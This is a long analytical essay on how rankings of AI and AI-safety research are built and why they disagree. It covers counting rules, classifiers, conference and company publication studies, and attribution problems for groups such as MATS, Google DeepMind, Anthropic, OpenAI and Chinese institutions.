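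In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, an analysis for AI World, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined all the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. They counted each affiliation once per paper (whole counting), and an author with posts at both a university and a company could earn credit for both. They noted that many leading authors now hold such dual roles. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* gives the resulting order as Tsinghua, Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

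Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, from a website that collects conference statistics, ranks Tsinghua first with 859, Peking University second with 607 and Google third with 550. The site probably counts authors rather than papers, since it lists 12,046 for China and 9,058 for the United States, and the conference accepted fewer than 5,300 papers. A paper by six people at Tsinghua would then add six to Tsinghua's total. That could explain why Google is second in one table and third in the other, if Google tends to have fewer authors on each paper than Peking University does. Paper Copilot's top eight includes no American university, and Google is the only company. But the University of Illinois announced that it was in the top five at the same conference, in the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *Illinois AI research among the top five most-published at NeurIPS 2025*.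 The university must have used a different count or a narrower group of competitors. It presented its high number of papers as showing "strength and leadership".

The analysis of ICLR 2026 best shows how much the rule matters, because its compiler, the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy, tried three counting rules. The 332 papers credited to Tsinghua come from whole counting. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that lead attribution, which credits a paper only to the first author's institution, reduced this to 174, just over half. Tsinghua stayed in first place. The comparison between countries was less stable. Mainland China led by almost 12 percentage points under whole counting, but the United States led by 28.3% to 28.1% under fractional counting.

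The change in counting rule may not explain all of that difference. The newspaper describes the whole-counting figures as shares among the 50 largest contributors. If the fractional figures cover every institution, papers from smaller American universities and companies would appear only in the fractional figures. The ranking of countries also depends on which papers are counted. AI World found that Chinese institutions had about 40% of the author affiliations on posters at the same conference but only 30% on oral papers, the 4% that the organisers select for talks. The American shares were the other way round.

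Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent had 447 papers between them at ICLR 2026, according to 鉅亨網, and the South China Morning Post described Chinese and American companies as neck and neck. The American companies it names are Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable models and employ many safety researchers. The totals for the named companies may overstate their contributions, since whole counting gives a company full credit for a university's paper even if just one employee helped with it.

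The main tables, side by side:

| Compiler | Papers | Credit rule | Leading institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuvpilo | NeurIPS and ICML 2019 | Apparently fractional | Google 167.3, Stanford 82.3, MIT 69.8 |
| MacroPolo | NeurIPS 2019 | Fractional, by author | Google, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon |
| AI World | NeurIPS 2025 | Whole | Tsinghua, Google, Peking |
| Paper Copilot | NeurIPS 2025 | Probably one credit per author | Tsinghua 859, Peking 607, Google 550 |
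| Lopushanskyy | ICLR 2026 | Whole | Tsinghua 332, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang |

The scores in different rows are not comparable. Google's 167.3 and Tsinghua's 859 are in different units, and the conferences grew a great deal between 2019 and 2025.

### How much work a paper represents

All of these rules count every accepted paper equally. Luo tested this assumption across computer science. In 2024 the three leading machine learning conferences published 9,364 papers, while the three leading conferences on the theory of algorithms published 191. The difference could be because more people work on machine learning, so Luo estimated the number of academics per paper.

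Luo used the CSRankings database to count the academics in each area from 2019 to 2023, and divided anyone who published in several areas equally among them. Machine learning had the equivalent of 1,717 academics and 22,851 papers, or about 0.075 academics per paper. Algorithms had 483 academics and 2,121 papers, or about 0.23 academics per paper. An algorithms paper therefore took about three times as much effort as a machine learning paper. On Luo's scale, where an average machine learning paper counts as 1, the figure was 3.03 for algorithms, 3.15 for computer security, 2.53 for human-computer interaction and 0.83 for computer vision. It was 4.41 for logic and verification, which includes methods for proving that a program behaves as intended.

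These differences matter for safety because safety researchers work in several of these fields. One university group might test language models and publish at machine learning conferences, while another of the same size tries to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits and publishes at verification conferences. On Luo's averages, a ranking that adds up papers would make the first group look more than four times as productive as the second.

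Luo's figures assume that academics in every field put in the same effort each year and that most of this effort goes into papers for top conferences. Luo admits that the second assumption is weak in areas such as bioinformatics, where many researchers prefer journals. The calculation also includes all the papers at a conference but only the academics in the database. Companies write many machine learning papers, and their staff are not in the database, so a machine learning paper probably takes more work than the estimate implies. The true gap between fields may be smaller than three or four to one.

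The figures are also averages for whole fields, while most safety papers are compared with each other within machine learning. One NeurIPS paper may report a few weeks of sending questions to a public model, and another a year of training models to see when they learn to deceive. Nobody has published a conversion rate between these two kinds of paper. Luo also warns against using the points to judge individual academics, who might respond by moving to fields where a paper counts for more.

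### From AI papers to safety papers

Such a ranking is good evidence of activity in general AI research. A university with 300 papers at one selective conference must have many people who can design experiments, run them and convince reviewers. Those skills are useful in safety research too, so the ranking is also some evidence of what the university could do if it turned to safety.

To find out whether anyone at a university works on safety now, someone has to decide which of its papers are about safety and count only those. Ranking institutions by that count may produce a very different order. ETO found that safety is a very small part of AI research in both the United States and China, and that American researchers lead in it, even though the five institutions with the most AI articles are all Chinese. Suppose a university has 300 papers, of which 1% concern safety, and a small institute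 has 12, of which half do. The institute has six safety papers to the university's three, although the university has 25 times as many papers overall.

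## Counts of AI safety papers

About a quarter of a million AI papers appear every year, so anyone counting the ones about safety has to leave most of the sorting to software, as the two largest counts do. One covers AI research in general and the other covers only three conferences, and they put different institutions at the top.

### ETO's broad count

ETO defines AI safety research as work to make sure that AI systems do their intended job in real use, with few harmful side effects. This includes work on image classifiers that fail in bad weather, racial bias in credit scores, and language models that don't follow their users' intentions. It also includes governance measures and user training, if they affect how a system performs. ETO leaves out most research on privacy, the use of AI against problems such as crime, and indirect effects, such as whether AI might destabilise some governments.

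Some of the exclusions could hurt specialised safety institutes. Research agendas don't count, and policy research and papers that mainly reframe a problem probably don't either. A literal reading would exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list of open problems that became one of the best-known papers in the field. A small institute that is good at identifying problems would get little credit for it.

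To apply the definition, staff at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology first labelled a sample of articles by hand and revised the definition over several rounds. ETO then assembled simple rules for guessing whether an article is about safety from keywords or clues such as the year of publication. It tested the rules on some of the labelled articles and kept those with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74% of the articles a rule picked out were about safety. ETO used these rules to put rough labels on a training set and trained a classifier on the labels. It checked the classifier against articles it had held back, then ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

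Each rule had a precision of at least 74%, and the classifier, which combines many rules, may do better. But precision doesn't measure how many safety articles the rules missed. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and that its figures are estimates. Errors distort a ranking if they affect some institutions more than others. They probably cluster near the edges of the definition, in general work on robustness and explainability, so a university with a big computer vision department would have more of them than an institute that works only on language models.

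ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that a classifier found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published the most. Tsinghua University came fifth, and the other nine institutions in the top ten were American. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which leads ETO's ranking for AI as a whole, was not in the top ten. When ETO counts only the most cited 10% of each year's safety articles, the Academy and Oxford enter the top ten, and Carnegie Mellon comes first.

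ETO's data omit non-public research and articles that appeared only in Chinese. The language limit lowers Chinese institutions' totals by an unknown amount. Excluding non-public research mostly affects companies, so Google's first place reflects only the work it chose to release.

The ranking also changed between editions. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, ranked Google first for highly cited articles, followed by Stanford and MIT. It counted about 30,000 articles, 40% of them with American authors, compared with 30% in the newer edition. The newer edition therefore has about 15,000 more articles but only about 1,500 more with American authors, although the two share five of their six years. One extra year of research is unlikely to explain this, and the underlying records probably changed too. For example, more of them may lack an author's country.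 A difference of one or two places in either ranking therefore doesn't mean much.

### Safety papers at three conferences

A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety, meaning risks from advanced models and models that act against human intentions; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Much of what ETO calls safety therefore falls outside the safety class, which contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

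| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

More than 90% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so a ranking over all eight years mostly reflects the last three. Pioneering work from 2019 barely affects an institution's rank, because the three conferences together accepted only nine safety papers that year.

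The model also assigned each safety paper one of 17 subjects. The largest was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, with 657 papers. Alignment training (teaching models to behave as people intend) had 457, adversarial robustness had 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) had 286. Together these four subjects make up 73% of the safety papers.

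The count includes interpretability as safety research but excludes explainability. Many papers could plausibly be classed as either, and the model classified each one from its abstract alone. The compilers describe the border as fuzzy and have published their instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can check a decision. A stricter definition of interpretability could remove a good part of the largest subject, including many papers from any institution that specialises in it.

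Other subjects hardly appear. Control, the study of how to prevent a model from causing harm even if it is trying to, had nine papers in eight years. Model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it, had five. Biological risk had three, and AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, had two. Some of these numbers are too low because each paper gets only one label, and a paper that trains a deceptive model might be counted under "scheming and deception", which had 34. Even so, a group that works mainly on control would have few papers in this count, however good its work was.

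The compilers warn that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of safety work. They present their data as a record of how safety research has entered mainstream machine learning, and advise against reading it as a survey of the whole safety field. They also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes contradicted each other.

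### Why 2% and 8.3% do not conflict

ETO reports a smaller share despite using a much broader definition, mainly because its figures stop in 2023, just before the conference share jumped from 1.5% to 4.2%. From 2019 to 2023, the three conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or just under 1%. ETO's broader definition gives a share about twice as large for nearly the same period.

The venues also differ: ETO searches AI articles of all kinds, including those in fields where language models drew little interest, whereas the three conferences publish much of the research on these models. A similar classification of all AI articles in 2026 might give a share well below 8.3%.

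The absolute numbers are even further apart, with 45,000 articles in one count and 215 in the other for almost the same years.

### Who leads the conference papers

To count papers by institution, the compilers searched the full text of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each name was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention, and chose the organisation that presumably led the paper.

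By lead attribution, MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, is first with 48 papers. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, has 46 and Google DeepMind has 42. When every affiliation counts, companies rank highest, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Google DeepMind therefore led only 39% of the papers on which its name appears. OpenAI led at most 42 of its 74, since it is not in the top three by lead attribution.

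The compilers attribute the gap to the fact that company researchers often co-author and mentor work that other organisations lead. Neither figure distinguishes an employee who gave advice once a fortnight from one who designed the main experiment.

MATS ranks first partly because of a special rule. The compilers credit a fellow's paper to the organisation that hosts the fellowship, even if the paper names it only in the acknowledgements. If a doctoral student wrote a paper during a MATS fellowship, listed her university as her affiliation and thanked MATS at the end, MATS would get the credit and her university would not. This is reasonable if MATS found her the mentor and the project. But another institution may employ the mentor, and the student will leave when the fellowship ends. The 48 papers are good evidence that MATS can recruit people and organise research, but weaker evidence of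 what it could do if the mentors' employers stopped letting them take part.

The compilers also deliberately applied a looser rule to organisations that are not companies. They credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored, but credited a company only if its own people led the work. If at least five of Mila's 46 papers were credited this way, applying the company rule to every organisation would put Mila behind Google DeepMind.

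The top three organisations are close to tied. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is about five papers for an organisation with 40 or 50. The gap between MATS and Google DeepMind is six. The misses may also be uneven, because the compilers searched the first page and the start of the acknowledgements and could have overlooked a mentor thanked deep in an appendix.

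The list of organisations is a more serious limit. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with full text available, only about 600 had a confirmed link to any organisation or funder on the list. For 2026, the figure was 150 of 954. The rest presumably came mostly from ordinary university departments and companies with no special reputation for safety. The table therefore ranks dedicated safety organisations and a few large laboratories, and can't show whether Carnegie Mellon or Tsinghua now has more safety researchers than MATS has fellows.

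### Papers that need several institutions

Lead attribution and whole counting both assume that each institution's capacity is independent of other organizations. The acknowledgements in the conference papers give some reason to doubt this. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, is acknowledged in 120 of the papers, more than ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder. It does not appear in a ranking of research institutions, but some of those papers would probably not exist without its money.

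*What holds AI safety together?*, by doctoral students in social science at Columbia University, maps co-authorship between institutions in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Two institutions are linked if their researchers wrote a paper together, and the strength of the link is ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each institution. A ten-author paper gives a link of 3.26 if the authors are split five and five, and 2.30 if they are split nine and one. About 96% of the institutions belong to a single connected network.

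Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had more papers in this collection than any other institution. But they ranked much lower than elite universities, which came top, on eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for institutions with strong links to other well-connected ones. The students conclude that the companies are insular. If they are right, a company's papers would be better evidence of what it can do alone than a university's papers are.

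The conference data show the opposite, since other organisations led 65 of Google DeepMind's 107 papers. The choice of papers could explain the difference. The students hand-picked papers to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, starting with landmark papers and checking their selection against four expert reading lists. Landmark papers from companies may well have many in-house authors, whereas the conference data include many less famous papers to which a company contributed one mentor.

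The study also finds that researchers who list different institutions on different papers are important for keeping the network connected. They make up less than 10% of all authors but, according to the students, over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Betweenness measures how often the shortest route between two other authors runs through a given person. The two figures can't both refer to all 1,815 authors, because a quarter of them is about 454 people, and 60% of that is 272, well over 10% of the total. The students may have taken the percentile only among authors with a score above zero.

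The method also produces part of the pattern. All the co-authors of a paper are directly linked to each other, so someone with only one paper is never on the shortest route between two others and always scores zero. Researchers who list different institutions on different papers have at least two papers, so none of them score zero for this reason. A fairer test would compare them with authors who wrote several papers at a single institution.

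Most of these researchers changed jobs in mid-career, and publication counts may not reflect these moves. When a professor moves to a company, the university loses her skills but keeps her papers in its total. If a small group relied on her, a count over several years may overstate the group's current capacity.

Readers who commented on the study thought 200 papers were too few. One said that MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and suggested that universities might look central because fellowship programmes draw their mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that this could distort the result, since fellows may also list the university where they are studying. A fellow's paper could therefore strengthen a university's position in the students' network and also add to MATS's total in the conference count. MATS's 48 conference papers are about a quarter of the 185, which gives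 a rough idea of the conference count's coverage, though the 185 includes papers that MATS did not lead.

If a paper needed a MATS fellow, a mentor from a company and a grant, no rule for dividing credit can show what each could have done alone. A government that wants to know what one institution could do unaided would learn more from papers whose authors, mentors and equipment all came from that institution. A funder who can bring several partners together has less need to restrict the count to such papers.

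### Chinese institutions

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, keeps a database of Chinese research on the safety of frontier models. Its scope is narrower than ETO's, but it includes preprints as well as published papers, so work can appear in it long before a conference accepts it, or without ever being presented at one. In May 2024, Concordia AI reported that Chinese researchers were producing nearly 15 such papers a month and identified 11 key research groups.

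At that rate China would produce about 180 frontier safety papers a year. ETO's data, which exclude articles published only in Chinese, imply about 900 safety articles a year with Chinese authors (12% of 45,000, spread over six years). ETO's broader definition must account for most of the difference. But 180 is still more than the 101 safety papers that the three big conferences accepted worldwide in 2023. Although the definitions differ, a conference count from that time would probably have missed much of the Chinese work in Concordia AI's database.

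The choice of subjects also affects how Chinese institutions rank. Concordia AI found that Chinese groups did less research on interpreting frontier models than on other topics, such as robustness. Interpretability is the largest subject in the conference classification, so Chinese institutions would probably rank higher under a stricter distinction between interpretability and explainability.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory has roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database. The state-backed laboratory has a dedicated safety programme but also develops the InternLM models. ChinaTalk notes that none of China's largest safety institutions works primarily on safety. Their total staff and budgets would therefore be a poor measure of their safety research, while a count of safety papers at least separates that research from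 their other work.

Some Chinese safety work consists of evaluations, which a paper count can miss. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* described a separate database of over 40 Chinese safety evaluations and noted that several government-backed groups carry out such evaluations.

Low counts can also miss people who would do safety research if someone paid them. ChinaTalk describes ambitious graduates in Beijing who wanted to work on safety full time but found hardly any jobs, because independent safety organisations in China have almost no money. If that is typical, China could expand its safety research faster than its current paper count suggests, provided the money came from a source the government accepts.

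CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. It began in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked at Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions. Their papers will normally list those employers, so CnAISDA could have few or no papers under its own name, however much expertise it can draw on.

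## Studies of what AI companies publish

AI companies release much of their safety research on their own websites, and conference counts such as *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* leave out reports and blog posts. Several groups of researchers have therefore collected the companies' work from websites, preprint servers and databases. They rank the same few companies in different orders, mainly because they searched different sources and counted different things.

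### Finding a company's papers

In 2024, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams wrote an early study of what AI companies publish for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They took papers from the companies' websites and searched arXiv for titles with certain keywords. They assigned papers to companies by first author, which excluded work that a company's researchers had mentored but an outsider had led. In the conference data, most papers that name Google DeepMind are of that kind.

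IAPS first reported 61 papers, and its web page still gives that number. After the authors corrected a programming error, the total rose to 80, so the first version had missed almost a quarter of the papers. The correction also reduced the number of safety research areas with no papers from any of the companies from three to two. The authors used such gaps to suggest where governments and philanthropists might need to step in, so the error could have influenced funding decisions.

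Of the 80 papers, 19 were on interpretability. Another 10 were on robustness and nine on safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. Three were on power-seeking and three on honesty. Most of the other 36 were about improving the human feedback that developers use to train models.

In *IAPS*, a post that shared the study on the forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman (2024) called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and sometimes leaves out valuable work in other forms. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated that the dataset lacked about half of the company's interpretability output, and listed five missing papers and two blog posts. Delaney replied that neither search had found most of the papers, and that adding them afterwards would treat the companies inconsistently.

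The study counted Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", a series of research notes, because Anthropic's website listed them as papers. It left out Google DeepMind's blog posts, which Conmy thought were of a comparable standard. Delaney preferred to follow each company's own idea of a paper, even if Google DeepMind had a higher bar than Anthropic. This rule is clear, but it lets a company raise its count by calling its notes papers.

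These omissions were large enough to change the companies' ranking. Delaney and his co-authors credited Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, apparently before the correction raised the total to 19. The other two companies had five between them, so adding Conmy's seven items would have made their combined total equal to Anthropic's.

### Gaps in the databases

A bigger collection doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared five companies with six American universities and classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, a broad category that includes bias, privacy and policy. To find these papers, they searched titles and abstracts for words such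 as "safety", "risk" and "evaluation", which removed about half the collection. An OpenAI language model then rejected most of the rest.

Their main source, OpenAlex, listed no papers as Anthropic's. OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers, and Anthropic's researchers post many of their papers on arXiv, so some of these may be in the database without a link to the company. Either way, d in the earlier model is zero for Anthropic, and a ranking based on OpenAlex alone would credit it with no papers however much research it did.

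Strauss and colleagues filled the gap with research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites. This made the data on those two companies more complete but the comparison with the others less even. The researchers included a paper from OpenAlex only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model" or "transformer", but they counted everything on Anthropic's and OpenAI's research pages except system cards as generative AI, including blog posts with original research. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they warn that they probably underestimated the companies' impact as a result.

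Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, had already encountered the same weakness. For *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) found so few usable OpenAlex records for OpenAI that they identified 82 more works and labelled them by hand. They did not do this for the other companies. Adding the works was sensible, but it makes OpenAI's total depend partly on how thoroughly the researchers searched.

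The studies also differ in how they count Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups. Conmy recalled that the IAPS study did not count Google's research outside DeepMind from before the merger. Strauss and colleagues put everything from Google and DeepMind under one name. Cottier and colleagues kept the two separate because DeepMind had long operated with considerable independence. In their count of AI papers from 23 companies, Google came second and DeepMind 14th.

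### Papers and citations

Strauss and colleagues used fractional counting, dividing citations as well as papers among the authors. For all generative AI research, including safety, this gives:

| Institution | Papers | Citations per paper | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 | 69,453 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 19 | 17,030 |
| Stanford | 828 | 24 | 19,701 |
| MIT | 607 | 20 | 12,276 |
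| University of Washington | 433 | 30 | 13,010 |
| Berkeley | 421 | 23 | 9,705 |
| New York University | 411 | 17 | 7,136 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 | 11,973 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 | 8,127 |

Carnegie Mellon has 13.7 times as many papers as OpenAI, but OpenAI has about 14.3 times as many citations per paper, which puts it 4% ahead on total citations. Carnegie Mellon ranks second by number of papers, fourth by total citations and tenth by citations per paper, while OpenAI ranks joint ninth, third and first on the same measures.

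Such a narrow lead could easily be an accident of the data, which contain a known error. Strauss and colleagues noticed that the collection seemed to lack OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. That paper has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors, so OpenAI should get all of them. The collection included an earlier version under another title, but without those citations. Adding them would raise OpenAI's total to about 30,700 and leave its number of papers at 64. OpenAI would overtake Stanford for second place, and its lead over Carnegie Mellon would grow from 4% to 80%.

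The missing citations also affect the results for safety research. Strauss and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by Google DeepMind, have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. The missing paper is about alignment, one of their safety categories. Anthropic has 8,127 citations for all its research, so counting the missing paper would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on safety citations.

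A mistake like this affects a paper count less. One missing paper changes Carnegie Mellon's total by about 0.1% and OpenAI's by less than 2%. With the correction, a single paper would account for about 42% of OpenAI's citations. Those citations show that the people who wrote the paper could do very influential work at the time. If several of them later left, new citations to the paper would still count toward OpenAI's total.

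Age also affects citation totals. In this study, a paper from 2020 had about five years to collect citations, while a paper from early 2025 had a few months. Cottier and colleagues reduced the advantage of older papers by counting only citations from the year of publication and the next three years. They found that this choice did not affect their conclusions, but their study covered 13 years, so most papers had time to attract readers. Over five years, citations would make a company that had recently expanded its research look weaker than it was.

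Fractional counting also lowers the companies' total considerably, from 2,540 papers to 1,527, because about two fifths of the credit goes to authors elsewhere. Yet Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the five companies and the six universities. Most of the outside authors presumably worked at other institutions, including fellowship programmes such as MATS. The companies may therefore collaborate more widely than their limited co-authorship with these universities suggests.

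The counts are also uncertain because Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to a single institution, choosing one of the eleven they studied whenever the author listed one. A researcher who listed the University of Toronto first and Google second would count entirely for Google. This inflates the totals of all eleven institutions, probably most for those that share many staff with institutions outside the study.

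### Safety as a share of a company's research

Total papers depend heavily on a company's size, so someone who wants to know its priorities might prefer the share of its research that concerns safety. Calculating this share requires care. One table in the study by Strauss and colleagues lists 383 company papers on safety and reliability and 2,157 under "All Generative AI", compared with 795 and 6,104 for universities. These four numbers add up to 9,439, the size of the whole collection, so the "All Generative AI" row must exclude the safety papers.

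The fractional figures confirm that the "all" row excludes safety papers. The companies' 255 safety papers and the 1,272 papers in their "all" row add up to 1,527, the total that the study gives for them elsewhere. The universities' 438 and 3,140 likewise add up to their total of 3,578. Safety papers therefore make up 16.7% of the companies' papers and 12.2% of the universities'. Dividing by the "all" row would incorrectly give 20% and 13.9%. The companies have the larger share under both calculations.

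*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) compares 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index. Finke used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's results over time. The estimated share of safety work rose for OpenAI, rose slightly for DeepMind, and fell steadily for Anthropic. The decline surprised Finke because people in AI safety generally regard Anthropic as the most committed of the three.

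There is little data for drawing conclusions about trends. OpenAI's posts from 2016 to 2025 average about six a year, so reclassifying one post can move a year's share by around 17 percentage points. When Finke reposted the study on LessWrong, he added that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. A title can also reveal little about a paper's subject. Anthropic has published a safety study called "Subliminal Learning", and someone who saw only those two words could reasonably think it was about training models faster.

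Finke suggested that Anthropic's share might have fallen because the teams that build products, such as the programming tool Claude Code, began to publish more, while the share of research on safety stayed the same. He still concluded that Anthropic's reputation came mostly from its work around 2023. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since the share of publications on safety can fall while the safety programme grows. If a company published 10 safety posts out of 12 in one year and 15 out of 30 in a later year, the share would fall from 83% to 50% although the number of safety posts rose by half.

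A reader of the LessWrong version found a more basic problem, which is that the research page Finke used leaves out many posts from Anthropic's separate alignment blog. The reader had a language model compile 15 examples, nearly all of them safety research. If most of them date from the later years, as seems likely from their subjects, the omission would have created part of the downward trend. Suppose the research page had 30 posts in the latest year, 12 of them on safety, and left out another 14 safety posts. The safety share would be 40% without the missing posts and 59% with them. Finke replied that he would probably have to make a second version that included the blog.

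Neel Nanda argued that the important measure is the share of work on frontier language models that concerns safety, and that the companies publish little of their work on these models. More complete data would not answer this objection. DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models, which it can publish without helping competitors. Its list of papers therefore contains more research on other subjects than the lists of companies without a large science programme.

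Safety's share of a company's publications can differ widely from its share of the company's research. In a hypothetical example, two companies each complete 100 studies of language models in a year, 20 of them on safety. Each publishes half of its safety studies and a tenth of the rest, or 10 safety papers and eight others. Safety makes up 20% of their language model research but 56% of their language model papers. The second company also publishes 40 papers on biology and physics, which lowers safety's share of its publications to 17%. If the first company became more open and published a quarter of its non-safety studies, safety's share of its publications would fall from 56% to 33%, even though its research had not changed.

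Finke asked whether better filtering of the public data would help or whether private data was necessary. He wrote that he had never worked at such a company but would have expected successful results to appear after about six months. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at DeepMind, answered that private data would be necessary because the companies rarely share research that improves the capabilities of frontier models. He is well placed to know what DeepMind holds back, though he also has some interest in explaining away its low score.

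He added that many companies still publish commercially useful safety work. If so, the number of safety publications is a better guide to a company's safety research than their share of all its publications. Both depend on how openly the company publishes safety research, but the share also depends on how openly it publishes everything else. A company may change that for commercial reasons while publishing safety research as openly as before.

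### Training runs, innovations and daily practice

To address the limits of paper counts, Cottier and colleagues also compared companies by citations, number of authors, largest training runs, and how often developers of large language models had adopted each company's innovations. Their publication data cover 66,175 works from 2010 to mid-2023. The study is about AI in general and is now mainly of historical interest, but few studies have compared publication counts so directly with other evidence of what companies could do.

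Microsoft published the most papers, followed by Google and IBM. OpenAI came last of the 23 companies, even counting the works the researchers had added by hand. It ranked 15th by citations and in the top three by citations per paper. It had also carried out the largest known training run, for GPT-4. IBM, Intel and Tencent ranked third, fifth and sixth by papers, but none was among the ten companies with the largest publicly announced training runs. Anyone guessing from paper counts which companies could train a frontier model would have chosen all three ahead of OpenAI.

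Anthropic was too new to appear in the publication figures, but the researchers estimated that its Claude 2 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, which would have made it the third largest training run up to that time. A big training run is direct evidence of two parts of capacity, computing power and access to an advanced model, but it doesn't show how many safety researchers a company has or what they are free to study.

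To compare innovations, Cottier and colleagues took the techniques listed in a survey of large language models and traced each one to the earliest paper that introduced it. They then checked which techniques the developers of the ten largest publicly documented models had used. Developers had adopted Google's techniques most often, even excluding DeepMind's, and OpenAI's about a third as often. Meta and DeepMind came next. OpenAI does far better on this measure than on a paper count, but the measure still omits techniques that the companies did not publish.

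Paper counts alone also give an incomplete picture of Chinese companies. Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth by number of papers but received far fewer citations per author than Google or Microsoft. Cottier and colleagues thought this might indicate a talent gap. They also noted that much Chinese AI work appears outside the academic venues that OpenAlex covers, and that Tencent had received more patents since 2010 than either Microsoft or Google.

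A company's daily operations can reveal abilities in safety research that its papers do not. Companies have records of how people use their systems and what goes wrong, which outside researchers can rarely see. A company could use these records to study whether its chatbot flatters users, persuades them of falsehoods or encourages them to depend on it. Strauss and colleagues found only six company papers on such behaviour, compared with 16 from universities. Their whole collection included just four papers on moderating and filtering what a model receives and produces, although companies rely on moderation and filtering every day.

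Some of these numbers are probably too low, because the researchers searched titles and abstracts for keywords and would have missed papers that used other terms. The universities published more on behaviour, but that can hardly mean they are better equipped for this research, since they have much less of the relevant data. A government that wanted a study of how chatbots affect their users would need the companies' cooperation, regardless of who had published more on the subject.

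### Where the rankings agree

The order of the companies is different again in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a more recent, hand-compiled guide to the field that includes blog posts as well as papers. It lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and six from Meta. The compilers tried to include early work that is hard to interpret, but say they mostly ended up with work that researchers can already write papers about.

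Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI appear in all the following counts:

| Source and measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues, generative AI papers | Google DeepMind, 969 | OpenAI, 64 | Anthropic, 62 |
| Strauss and colleagues, citations | Google DeepMind, 69,453 | OpenAI, 17,709 | Anthropic, 8,127 |
| Strauss and colleagues, citations per paper | OpenAI, 278 | Anthropic, 131 | Google DeepMind, 72 |
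| Finke, posts or papers on all subjects | Google DeepMind, 233 | Anthropic, 86 | OpenAI, 59 |
| Arb Research, selected safety outputs | Anthropic, 21 | Google DeepMind, 14 | OpenAI, 13 |

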